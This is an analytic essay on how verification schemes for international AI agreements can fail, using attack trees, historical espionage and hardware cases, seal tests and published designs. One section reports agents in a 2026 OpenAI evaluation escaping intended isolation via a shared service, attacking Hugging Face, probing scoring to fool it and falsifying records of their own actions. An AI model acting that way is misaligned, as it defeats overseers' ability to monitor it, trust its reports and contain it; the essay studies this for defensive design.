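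Suppose a scheme is open to 100 attacks, ten in each of ten classes. Every team knows the same nine classes and has a 1 in 2 chance of finding any given attack in them. One team will list about 45 attacks and five teams together about 87, but adding more teams will never bring the total above 90. Estimating the total from the overlap between their lists would also give about 90, because no list includes any attack from the tenth class. Of the 13 attacks that five teams miss, the ten in that class rest on the same principle, so an opponent who discovers it gains all ten.

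### Accidents and searches

Suppose that a system can fail in 100 equally likely ways and its designers have eliminated 95 of them. If the threat is accidents, only 5 in 100 of those that would once have caused harm still do, a twentyfold improvement.

An opponent can keep trying until something works. If it tries different paths in random order, the chance that the first t are all closed is

(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) × …

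with t factors, and the chance of success is 1 minus that product. The table also gives the figures for designers who have closed 99 paths.

| Paths tried | Chance of success with 5 open | Chance of success with 1 open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% |

With five paths open, 13 tries give the opponent a better than even chance. Accidents also repeat, and enough of them will eventually hit an open path, but hitting one doesn't make the next accident more likely to get through. Over 20 further occasions, accidents would get through about once on average, while an opponent who has found an open path can use it all 20 times unless somebody notices.

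The figure of 95 per cent also doesn't show which attacks are left, so it doesn't determine how much the opponent must spend. Suppose the 100 attacks cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. If the designers close the 95 cheapest, the cheapest remaining attack costs 96. If they close 95 at random, it costs about 17 on average, and if they leave the cheapest open, it costs 1.

A state that has signed an agreement on AI may also have helped negotiate the verification scheme. It would then know many of the attacks the designers considered, and wouldn't waste attempts on those they had blocked.

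### The cost of searching

A defender can reply that searching takes time and money, and that a failed attempt may give the opponent away. This is a good reply, and it is possible to work out how much it helps. Suppose each try succeeds with probability q, and each failed try exposes the opponent with probability d. If the opponent picks a path at random each time and continues until it succeeds or the defenders catch it, its chance of succeeding first is

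q / (q + (1 − q)d)

With 5 of 100 paths open, q is 0.05. The opponent then succeeds about 10 per cent of the time if half of all failed tries expose it, 34 per cent if one in ten does, and 84 per cent if one in a hundred does.

So designers can gain a lot by making failed attempts easier to notice. Raising d from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the opponent's chance from 84 to 34 per cent. Closing three of the last five paths while d stays at 1 per cent cuts it only to 67 per cent. Better detection can also help against attacks that nobody listed, if attempts at them disturb something the defenders watch.

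However, many tries don't have to take place where the defenders can see them. The state in the three-layer scheme owns the data centres, and could probably buy the same chips and meters and practise on them in private. Only the final attempt would then carry a risk. A failed try on the real equipment may also look like an ordinary malfunction, especially if malfunctions are common.

### Typewriters in Moscow

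In 1952, American security staff in Moscow found a microphone inside a carved Great Seal of the United States, a gift from Soviet schoolchildren that hung in the ambassador's residence. Maneki (2012) writes in *Learning from the Enemy*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), that until 1984 the United States believed the Soviets were using only bugs that picked up sound in a room.

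But from about 1976, the Soviets were also collecting text from electric typewriters as embassy staff typed it. They had put implants in 16 typewriters, 13 at the Moscow embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad. Encrypting a message after typing it did not protect it, because the Soviets already had the text.

The gap lasted about eight years, and the Americans came close to finding it after two. In 1978, inspectors discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters that year but X-rayed only the parts that supplied power, assuming that any modification would be there. Maneki explains that the implants ran on batteries at the time, so those parts were unchanged. (By her own dates, one implant that drew mains power had arrived in late 1977, so the technician presumably didn't examine that machine.) The technician had thought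 of the right object and the right kind of attack, but missed the implants because of a wrong assumption about where a modification would be.

Another clue was that the Soviets didn't allow their own staff to use electric typewriters for classified documents. An opponent's precautions can point to an attack missing from the defenders' list, but only if somebody asks what the precautions are for.

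The search that succeeded began after the NSA learned in August 1983 that another government had found a Soviet implant in its own embassy, in a different type of equipment. The agency concluded that the United States was probably a target too. It replaced the electronic equipment at the Moscow embassy, apart from many of the typewriters, and shipped about 11 tons of material home to inspect. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil in an X-ray of a typewriter's power switch. He later said he was lucky to find it, because he had looked at so many X-rays that he could easily have missed it.

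The foreign implant was very different from those in the typewriters, so the NSA could not use it as a template. But the agency learned from it that a class of attack existed in which the Soviets hid devices in office equipment. Once the agency knew that, it found an instance in less than a year, although many of the searchers had expected the device to be in the encryption machines.

The searchers also had trouble establishing what the embassy contained. It had no central inventory, and the diagrams often didn't match the equipment delivered. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI couldn't find out who had used the bugged machines or where the machines had been. Someone who checked a dependency map against those diagrams would not have known whether the map matched the equipment actually in the embassy.

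Unlike an accidental fault, the opponent also adapted to the inspections. The Soviets repeatedly improved the implants, producing five versions, and could switch them off remotely when inspectors were nearby. The design suggested that they knew which detection equipment the Americans used.

### Two decades of discarded guesses

A processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out early, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Chip designers assumed that the discarded work left behind nothing an attacker could use. In January 2018, several groups of researchers announced that it left traces attackers could use to read data the processor was supposed to keep private. They called the flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

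Intel had been selling processors that worked this way since 1995, so the gap lasted more than 20 years. Spectre also affected AMD processors and Arm designs. These companies competed and had separate engineering teams, but they made the same assumption. A verification scheme that bought its chips from all three to avoid depending on one would have had this flaw in every chip.

The ideas behind Meltdown were public long before anyone combined them. Textbooks described speculative execution, and security researchers had shown since the 1990s that small differences in timing can reveal secrets. Three teams then found Meltdown independently at about the same time, which suggests that related research had made the idea easier to reach. Another team could have found it too and kept it secret, so anyone who discovers a gap may not be the only one who knows about it.

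Nobody knows whether one did. The discoverers said in 2018 that an attack would probably leave no trace in ordinary logs.

Once researchers knew the class, they found many more variants, which they published later in 2018 and over the following years. Manufacturers often needed a new fix for each. A list of processor attacks drawn up in 2016 would have missed all of them, however many experts had contributed.

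### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In 2026 the searchers were AI systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as *agents*, which could take actions on a computer by themselves, and intended each one to work in isolation. But the agents could install software from a shared internal service that OpenAI's engineers had set up for that purpose, and they began to leave each other messages on it.

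According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first such note on 12 May, during training. An internal team noticed some of the messages later that month. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the service as a message board, but OpenAI reports in its technical account that the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down.

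Engineers then rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found, which also wiped the message board. The people leading the response hadn't realized that the board existed or understood why it mattered. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to leave messages through the same service. The engineers had blocked some instances of this attack class but not the whole class, because agents may be able to communicate through any shared service they can alter.

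Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what followed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI realised the extent of the activity only after an alert about unusual use of credentials on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first note.

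*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things Cotra was wrong about when she began the investigation, even though she already had OpenAI's first public statement and press reports of agents "leaving notes". She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that the reports of notes might be garbled, and that the agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks. In fact, most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the tests were scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The investigators discovered on their second-to-last day that agents had also been trying to falsify the records of their own actions.

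This case tests the reply that searching risks exposure. The agents' search set off alerts and caused an outage, and people saw parts of it in May, June and early July, but nobody with the authority to stop it understood what those parts meant together. In the formula, d is the chance that someone recognises an attempt for what it is, which can be far lower than the chance that a sensor registers it.

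The case also suggests that agents may look for another way to succeed when the intended way is closed to them. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

The comparison with a hostile state has limits. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a verification scheme would presumably keep its safeguards on. But Cotra notes that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. A state training a model in secret would try hard to hide it.

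### How an analysis ages

Even the most complete analysis possible can go out of date. One reason is that the system changes. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, so establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough. In the three-layer scheme, the power meters might have started with their own signing keys and moved to the shared service in a routine upgrade. The old map would then show an independence that no longer existed.

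Attackers' knowledge changes too, even if the system stays the same. A digital signature is secure only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on the difficulty of problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The standards are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, and a new verification scheme might well use them for its signing service.

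In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice problems, which one of its unreleased Claude models had found. The attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that using it against them would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) operations on a quantum computer would be far too few. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

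The result matters because the new attack's workload grows more slowly with n, the size of each component of the lattice. Doubling n roughly doubles the number of digits in the workload of the earlier attacks. The new attack's workload grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n if the number of components stays the same, so going from 256 to 512 would add only about a quarter to the number of digits. The standards reach their higher security levels by adding components and keeping n at 256, so the slower growth doesn't directly imply that they are weak. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

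The discovery made the difficulty of one leaf less certain but didn't add a class to the tree, because a careful analyst would already have had a branch for breaking the mathematics behind the signatures. The difficulty estimate had always depended on the best published attack, so an analyst who wrote "infeasible" in October was describing the research as of October. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic says its long-term confidence in this family of lattices has fallen.

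It was the second such result in four months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how researchers used another Claude model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was also meant to resist quantum computers. No system in use was affected, but designers who had tentatively chosen HAWK for their signing service would have had to reconsider.

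CIRG advises preparing for more surprises. It recommends building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Combining two signature schemes works like an AND node, because a forger has to break both. As with the diesel generators, this helps only to the extent that the two don't share a weakness.

How quickly a map goes out of date depends on how often new attacks appear, and nobody has a good estimate of that for verification schemes. At an invented rate of one new relevant class every 15 years on average, arriving at random, a map would have about a 51 per cent chance of lasting ten years without one. If AI systems sped up discovery to one every five years, the chance would fall to 14 per cent. An agreement on AI might have to last longer than ten years, which would lower both figures.

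### The cases we know about

All three gaps have an end date because somebody found them, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose each such gap has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, so that the average gap lasts 20 years. A researcher who collects cases ten years after a group of gaps opened will find only the 40 per cent that have been discovered, and those will have lasted about five years on average.

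An attack may also stay secret after it is discovered. The typewriter implants became public through a leak to television in March 1985, eight months after the NSA found the first one. More recently, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that AI companies have privately told the US government about discoveries that affect some of the encryption now in use. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but they haven't named the affected systems. Anyone who draws an attack tree this month may therefore leave out something that a few other people already know.

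There is also a bias in the other direction, because historians write about the embassy whose typewriters were bugged and seldom about one where the inspectors' list was good enough. The cases show that capable defenders with a strong motive to look have missed whole classes of attack for years, but not how often this happens. Neither treating them as typical nor ignoring them gives a designer a basis for estimating the frequency.

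## How far AI verification designs have been tested against adversaries

Designers who can't list every attack in advance can still have people try to beat their scheme. How much the designers learn depends on the attackers' resources. Critics can look for weaknesses in a written design. Engineers can build a prototype, which mainly shows whether the design works when nobody interferes. A hired team can attack the prototype with a few specialists and ordinary equipment, while a state could use custom-made hardware, secret software flaws and agents among the suppliers.

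Most published designs for verifying AI agreements have faced only criticism on paper. Engineers have built prototypes of some parts, and one project has arranged for an independent team to attack a small system. There is no public record of a state trying to defeat any of them.

### Six layers against four ways to cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design like the three-layer scheme, but larger and far more detailed. It applies to AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Companies would declare the large groups of chips they own and what they run on them. The other side would check these declarations with technology that protects trade secrets.

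A state could break such an agreement in four ways. It could lie about what a declared run did, truthfully declare a run that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run something undeclared on chips the other side knows about, or use hidden chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which is a set of similar mechanisms that together cover all four ways of cheating.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
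|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What the chips ran, from logs they keep themselves | The chips' suppliers may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work doesn't account for | Checking the declared work probably needs separate trusted computers |
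| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Violations that spying or intercepted signals bring to light | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, though how much is unclear. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on many open problems. Many of the technologies don't exist yet.

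They collected more than 20 candidate mechanisms from published work and their interviews, and assessed each for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and setup speed. They also looked for ways around each mechanism and revised it in response, then built the layers from those that did best. In 18 interviews, they asked experts to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions.

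They could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they warn that their list of mechanisms and their analysis may both be incomplete. The interviews check completeness less well than independent lists would have, because experts commenting on someone else's findings are in much the same position as the mechanics who judged a pruned fault tree.

### How independent the six layers are

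The attack tree for this design has a different shape from the one for the three-layer scheme. A state needs only one of the four ways to cheat, so the top of the tree is an OR node. Each branch has an AND node under it because the state must get past all six layers whichever way it chooses. In theory, that gives four minimal attack sets of six steps each.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state will choose the way of cheating least likely to expose it, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest branch. Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of the six layers if it lies about a declared run, and a 70 per cent chance if it uses hidden chips. If the layers are independent, it gets past all six 1.6 per cent of the time by lying and 12 per cent of the time with hidden chips. It would choose hidden chips, and better checks on declared runs would not change its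 chance of escaping detection.

These figures depend on the layers being independent. Baker and colleagues describe them as "largely independent" because they grouped mechanisms with similar assumptions and trade-offs into the same layer, so that each layer rests on distinctive assumptions. For example, only the on-chip layer assumes that the chips themselves will support the checking. If that assumption is false, a network tap can still work.

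This is a good way to keep one broken assumption from spreading, but it isn't a search for shared dependencies. Two layers can each have a distinctive assumption and still have others in common. Baker and colleagues' own account contains several candidates:

- Network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect. If the two layers used the same ones, a state that corrupted those computers would defeat both layers at once, and an attack with six steps would become an attack with five.
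- Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on somebody in the project talking. A state that staffs a secret project with a few very loyal people weakens all three.
- To check whether a declared AI model is dangerous, each technical layer has to run some test on it. If the test is poor, the model will pass whichever layer delivers it, and Baker and colleagues say that existing tests are limited.

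The second of these could matter a great deal. If the three layers based on people always succeeded or failed together, the state with hidden chips would in effect face four layers instead of six, and its chance of success would rise from 12 to 24 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, since intelligence agencies also intercept signals and break into computers. Designers would need a dependency map to learn how far it is from the truth, because they can't tell from the grouping alone.

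### Designs that start from other assumptions

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) groups mechanisms by three things a government might want to verify: where AI chips are, that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and that a safety test examines the right model. Scher and Thiergart drew on published work and discussions with experts, and they assume that the cheaters are well-resourced states. They suggest that their survey can be read as a study of how the United States and China would check on each other.

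This arrangement makes some dependencies easier to see. Inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Alternatively, a chip's location could be verified by how quickly it answers signals from known places. Scher and Thiergart state that both approaches rely on securing the supply chain for AI chips. Their method for detecting large training runs begins with locating the chips, so it has the same dependency. A chip that leaves the factory unrecorded could therefore escape all of these checks.

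They judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms would need years of research and development. Physical inspections could start immediately, and they argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. Relying on access makes an agreement possible sooner, but more of the scheme then depends on the inspectors and on the state that lets them in.

A November 2024 estimate was that engineers making a determined effort could probably design and test one type of add-on security processor for AI chips in less than two years. On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still not ready for use. In David's view, a treaty to pause training at that time would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors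 and satellites.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, compares two approaches to confidential computing that outsiders could verify. Newer designs try to avoid trusting any particular chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to cheat and have the world's best hacking abilities. Network taps would record a digital fingerprint of everything that passes between the machines, while the data stays with the operator. The other side would later pick fingerprints at random and have the matching data checked in a sealed facility. Several simple processors from different supply chains would calculate each fingerprint, so corrupting one would not be enough.

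That removes a weakness like the forgotten signing service, but the design then relies heavily on physical security, with guards, cameras and inspectors making sure that the taps stay correctly connected and nobody swaps the equipment. Cankaya acknowledges this, calls the threat model underdeveloped and asks specialists to find mistakes. Cankaya also says the design needs criticism on paper before anyone attacks a version in a laboratory.

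Cankaya also argues that defenders can add layers until cheating isn't worth the risk, because even a state that has practised on copies of the equipment has to get past all the layers together in every real attempt. The argument is strong if the layers are separate. Cankaya concedes that a state may be able to pass off an alarm as a malfunction, and says only testing can show which false alarms are typical.

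*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) specifies a device for capturing such fingerprints. The device would help verify that declared runs are described accurately and that known chips aren't doing anything undeclared. It isn't designed to find hidden data centres, so by itself it would leave open the branch of the attack tree that a cheating state might well prefer. By the paper's estimate, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

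### What engineers have built

Some components of AI verification designs are already on the market. Nvidia, Huawei and other chip designers have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data to each other. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests on an AI model confidentially. The pilot tried out part of a verification design, but the institute was working with Anthropic rather than acting as an attacker. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled hackers could break the current versions of Confidential Computing.

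Anthropic and several partners have built a prototype called FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested the prototype on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. The prototype includes a checking program that the developers proved sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

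FlashProve exists as a description in a paper, a version in Lean and the code that runs. Its developers don't promise that the three match, and they recommend comparing them by hand. A proof about one version may therefore not hold for the running code. FlashProve also shows only that a given model produced a given reply, not what other chips were doing at the time.

Another limit is the computing needed to produce a proof, which is about 72 times as much as producing the reply takes. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. If the 10 per cent limit applied to computing, an operator could prove about one reply in 720. Random checks at that rate would still have a 75 per cent chance of catching an operator who substituted another model for 1,000 replies, and would almost certainly catch one who did so for 5,000.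 However, random checks can only catch cheating in replies that the operator has recorded.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two larger pilots. Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computation to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up a system for outsiders to attack. The field is still fairly small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss such methods.

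Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test in which engineers will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that uses its computers for real work. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. The institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The two sides agreed before testing to publish the results, including failures.

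This is a much better test than asking the builders whether their system is secure, but the test is planned to last 18 months and has no results yet. Lucid describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to the 100,000 chips of a large data centre, and it can't detect undeclared chips.

Lucid's target is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. On 16 chips, that is less than two chips' worth of work, but if the same error applied in one direction across 100,000 chips, it would be 10,000 chips' worth. That is more than enough for the kind of project that Baker and colleagues want to detect. The computing estimate alone would not reveal such a project, though the other sensors might.

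Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that researchers have made good progress on the algorithms for repeating computations, but that work is behind schedule on securing the computers that would run them and on confirming that network taps are correctly installed. According to Amodo, nobody has started testing the repeated computations by attacking them.

### No known attack by a state

The institute's team will probably find flaws that Lucid missed. But even with government funding, the team lacks the means of an intelligence agency, which might have years to prepare, influence over a chip supplier and knowledge of unpublished flaws. If the system survives the 18 months, that will be evidence that it can resist attackers like the institute's team.

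Even cooperative trials between rival states are still only proposals. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (August 2026) discusses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) proposes an exchange between experts on verification. A state may have tested some of these designs in secret, and an agency that found a way to cheat would have little reason to announce it.

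One can object that this sets the bar too high. Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and arms control has never offered certainty. War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not calculations. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

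A verification scheme can be worth having without withstanding every attack, but governments need a rough idea of how much doubt remains to decide how much to accept. In 1963 they at least knew that instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. For most of the AI designs, nobody has yet measured the equivalent uncertainty.

Publishing designs lets people criticise them, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could also guide people who want to evade it.

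### Seals that one person could defeat

Outsiders have systematically attacked simpler equipment that inspectors have long used, such as tamper-indicating seals, which show whether somebody has opened a door or container. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all 79 designs they tested, including some in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control.

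The team went on to study 244 designs in detail, some mechanical and some electronic, at prices that differed by a factor of 10,000. For these tests, the attacker was one person with low-tech methods:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |

More than half of the designs were in use for critical purposes. About 19 per cent, or about 46 designs, had a role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. A design's use for critical purposes was therefore no evidence that it could withstand even a modest attack.

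Price also said little about how long a seal would take to defeat. In an earlier release, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than a second to its defeat time, on average. In the later data, the figure was about a quarter of a second, and the correlation between price and defeat time was only 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More advanced technology hardly helped. Designers of a verification scheme would need to test the reasonable assumption that an expensive electronic device is safer than a cheap mechanical one.

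The seal tests are a limited guide to AI verification. A seal is one small part of an inspection system, and a state would also have to get past guards and cameras to reach it. The network taps and processors in the AI designs are quite different from seals, so there is no reason to expect them to fail at the same rate. The attackers were also specialists in defeating seals, though their tools were ordinary.

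Still, the results support Cankaya's decision not to rely on seals alone to prevent tampering. They also suggest adding the seal model to a dependency map. If the same model protects the taps, the power meters and the servers, a state that learns to defeat it can use the method on all three. The tests also helped defenders, because the researchers thought that many of the seals could be greatly improved by minor, cheap changes, which a review on paper might never have prompted.

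### Practising with a friendly state

In a different area of arms control, the United Kingdom and Norway tested how inspectors could confirm that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. Hoibraten (2011) describes this as the first collaboration of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The two countries made contact in 2006 and began research in 2007. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012), they worked on managed access and an information barrier. Managed access procedures let inspectors into a secret site while hiding what they mustn't see. An information barrier is a system that measures an object but shows inspectors only a limited result.

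The United Kingdom and Norway tried out managed access in an exercise in Norway, with a first visit in December 2008 and a monitoring visit later. Norway played a state with nuclear weapons, and the United Kingdom played a state without them. The British team came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds the country's warheads. The Norwegian participants came from several research institutes and the country's radiation protection authority.

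The exercise followed a single imaginary warhead, which Hoibraten says the organisers considered the easiest task. A real agreement might cover thousands of warheads. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, describes the initiative as an equal, laboratory-based partnership. That suited developing procedures together, but the participants were allies with a shared interest in success, and the organisers didn't set out to test whether a determined host could cheat.

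Later exercises involved more countries but were also cooperative. NTI's *Risky Business* mentions LETTERPRESS, which a four-country partnership held at a British air force base in 2017. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes another, which France and Germany sponsored. Participants removed simulated nuclear material in real time in a German radiation laboratory, which made the exercise more realistic. It probably exposed practical problems that nobody would have found on paper.

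Rivals have also occasionally tested equipment together. Amodo presents the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI verification. In it, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The experiment showed that the instruments worked on a rival's territory and that both governments would allow them there. But each side was helping the other get a good measurement, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could fool the equipment.

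Designers could use a similar experiment with network taps or power meters to learn a good deal about installation, false alarms and what each government is willing to reveal. Organisers could also invite each state to attack the equipment, but a state that found a way through might keep it for later use and report that it had found nothing. Each government would therefore also want its own agencies, or an ally's, to attack the equipment before it signed, although they could try only the attacks they knew or could devise.

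## How much confidence a dependency map can support

Before signing an agreement, a government would probably have a dependency map and some test results, but no record of a rival state trying to beat the scheme. Its officials would want to get from "the map shows no single point of failure" to "a violation would be detected". That takes three premises:

- The map lists every layer and everything that each layer relies on.
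- Any route missing from the map doesn't matter, because it is too difficult to use or because a listed layer would catch it anyway.
- The opponent fits the threat model.

The premise about missing routes matters only when the list has gaps. It usually does, and the conclusion then depends mostly on a claim about routes that nobody has listed.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that no single step defeats the scheme. A state could still defeat it by combining several steps. If each of three layers independently misses 60 per cent of violations, about 22 per cent will get past all three, even though the scheme has no single point of failure. Officials therefore also need an estimate of how hard the listed attacks are to carry out.

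### Evidence on the three premises

Comparisons of independent teams give little reason to think that any one list is complete. The two antibiotic teams listed 83 failures between them, but only 17 were on both lists. The seven teams at the ammonia store all found the most severe accidents, but each team also listed some accidents that others did not.

The three-layer scheme has another single point of failure, which adding the signing service to the tree did not reveal. The corrected tree contains {*a*, *p*, *i*} and the signing service, {*s*}. But attestation, monitoring and inspection apply only to chips and sites that the inspectors know about, so a state that trains its model at a secret site with unregistered chips avoids all three.

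Published proposals also give this route less attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found 15 kinds of policy for controlling chips in monitored facilities, 11 for keeping track of new chips, and 8 for finding hidden ones. Two of the eight proposals had no policy for finding hidden chips.

The proposals otherwise overlap heavily. If the researchers had worked separately, the overlap would suggest that little was missing. But they probably read each other's work, and one of them contributed to two of the eight proposals, so the overlap is weak evidence of completeness.

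The missing routes might matter for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret project with 10,000 chips would need only about 1 in 450 of these 4.5 million, though an untraced chip isn't necessarily hidden. Satellites may also fail to spot a data centre with fewer than roughly 10,000 chips.

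Some neglected routes may turn out to be harmless, but until someone examines a route, dismissing it is a guess. People had proposed underwater data centres as a way to evade an agreement, but nobody had seriously investigated how easy they were to detect until *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assessed detection by heat, sound and visual surveillance.

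The designers write the threat model, so what they assume about the opponent is partly a choice. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, so their analysis does not cover a state that trained on those. Baker and colleagues point out that a state might combine several small violations, such as some undeclared work in known data centres and some on hidden chips. Each could stay below the threshold for its own check while the total exceeded the overall limit. They suggest lowering the threshold for each check, for instance to half of the overall limit.

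### A small calculated risk and the chance of a mistake

Officials who find all three premises plausible should still allow for being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can change a small probability. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, they have given its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

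P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

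For a verification scheme, let X be a violation that escapes detection. Suppose that each of three layers fails 10 per cent of the time and that the map shows nothing they share. The calculated chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the map omits a shared cause that defeats all three:

P(X) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times the map's figure. The arithmetic is similar to that in the earlier example, where the state had a 1 in 20 chance of controlling the signing service. But here the 5 per cent is a measure of the designers' doubt about their own map, and they can't say what the missing cause is.

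Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possible omission, which changes what is worth improving:

| Change | Chance that a violation escapes |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Improve the three layers so that each fails 1% of the time | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time and shares the omitted cause | 5.0% |
| Halve the chance of an omitted shared cause | 2.6% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time and doesn't share the omitted cause | 0.5% |

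The designers can't know whether a fourth layer shares the omitted cause, but they can make that less likely by choosing a layer as different as possible from the others.

The assumption that the omitted cause always defeats all three layers is pessimistic. If the state could exploit it only one time in five, the total would be about 1.1 per cent, which is still eleven times the calculated risk. For the total to stay below 0.2 per cent, the state would have to be able to exploit it less than about 2 per cent of the time.

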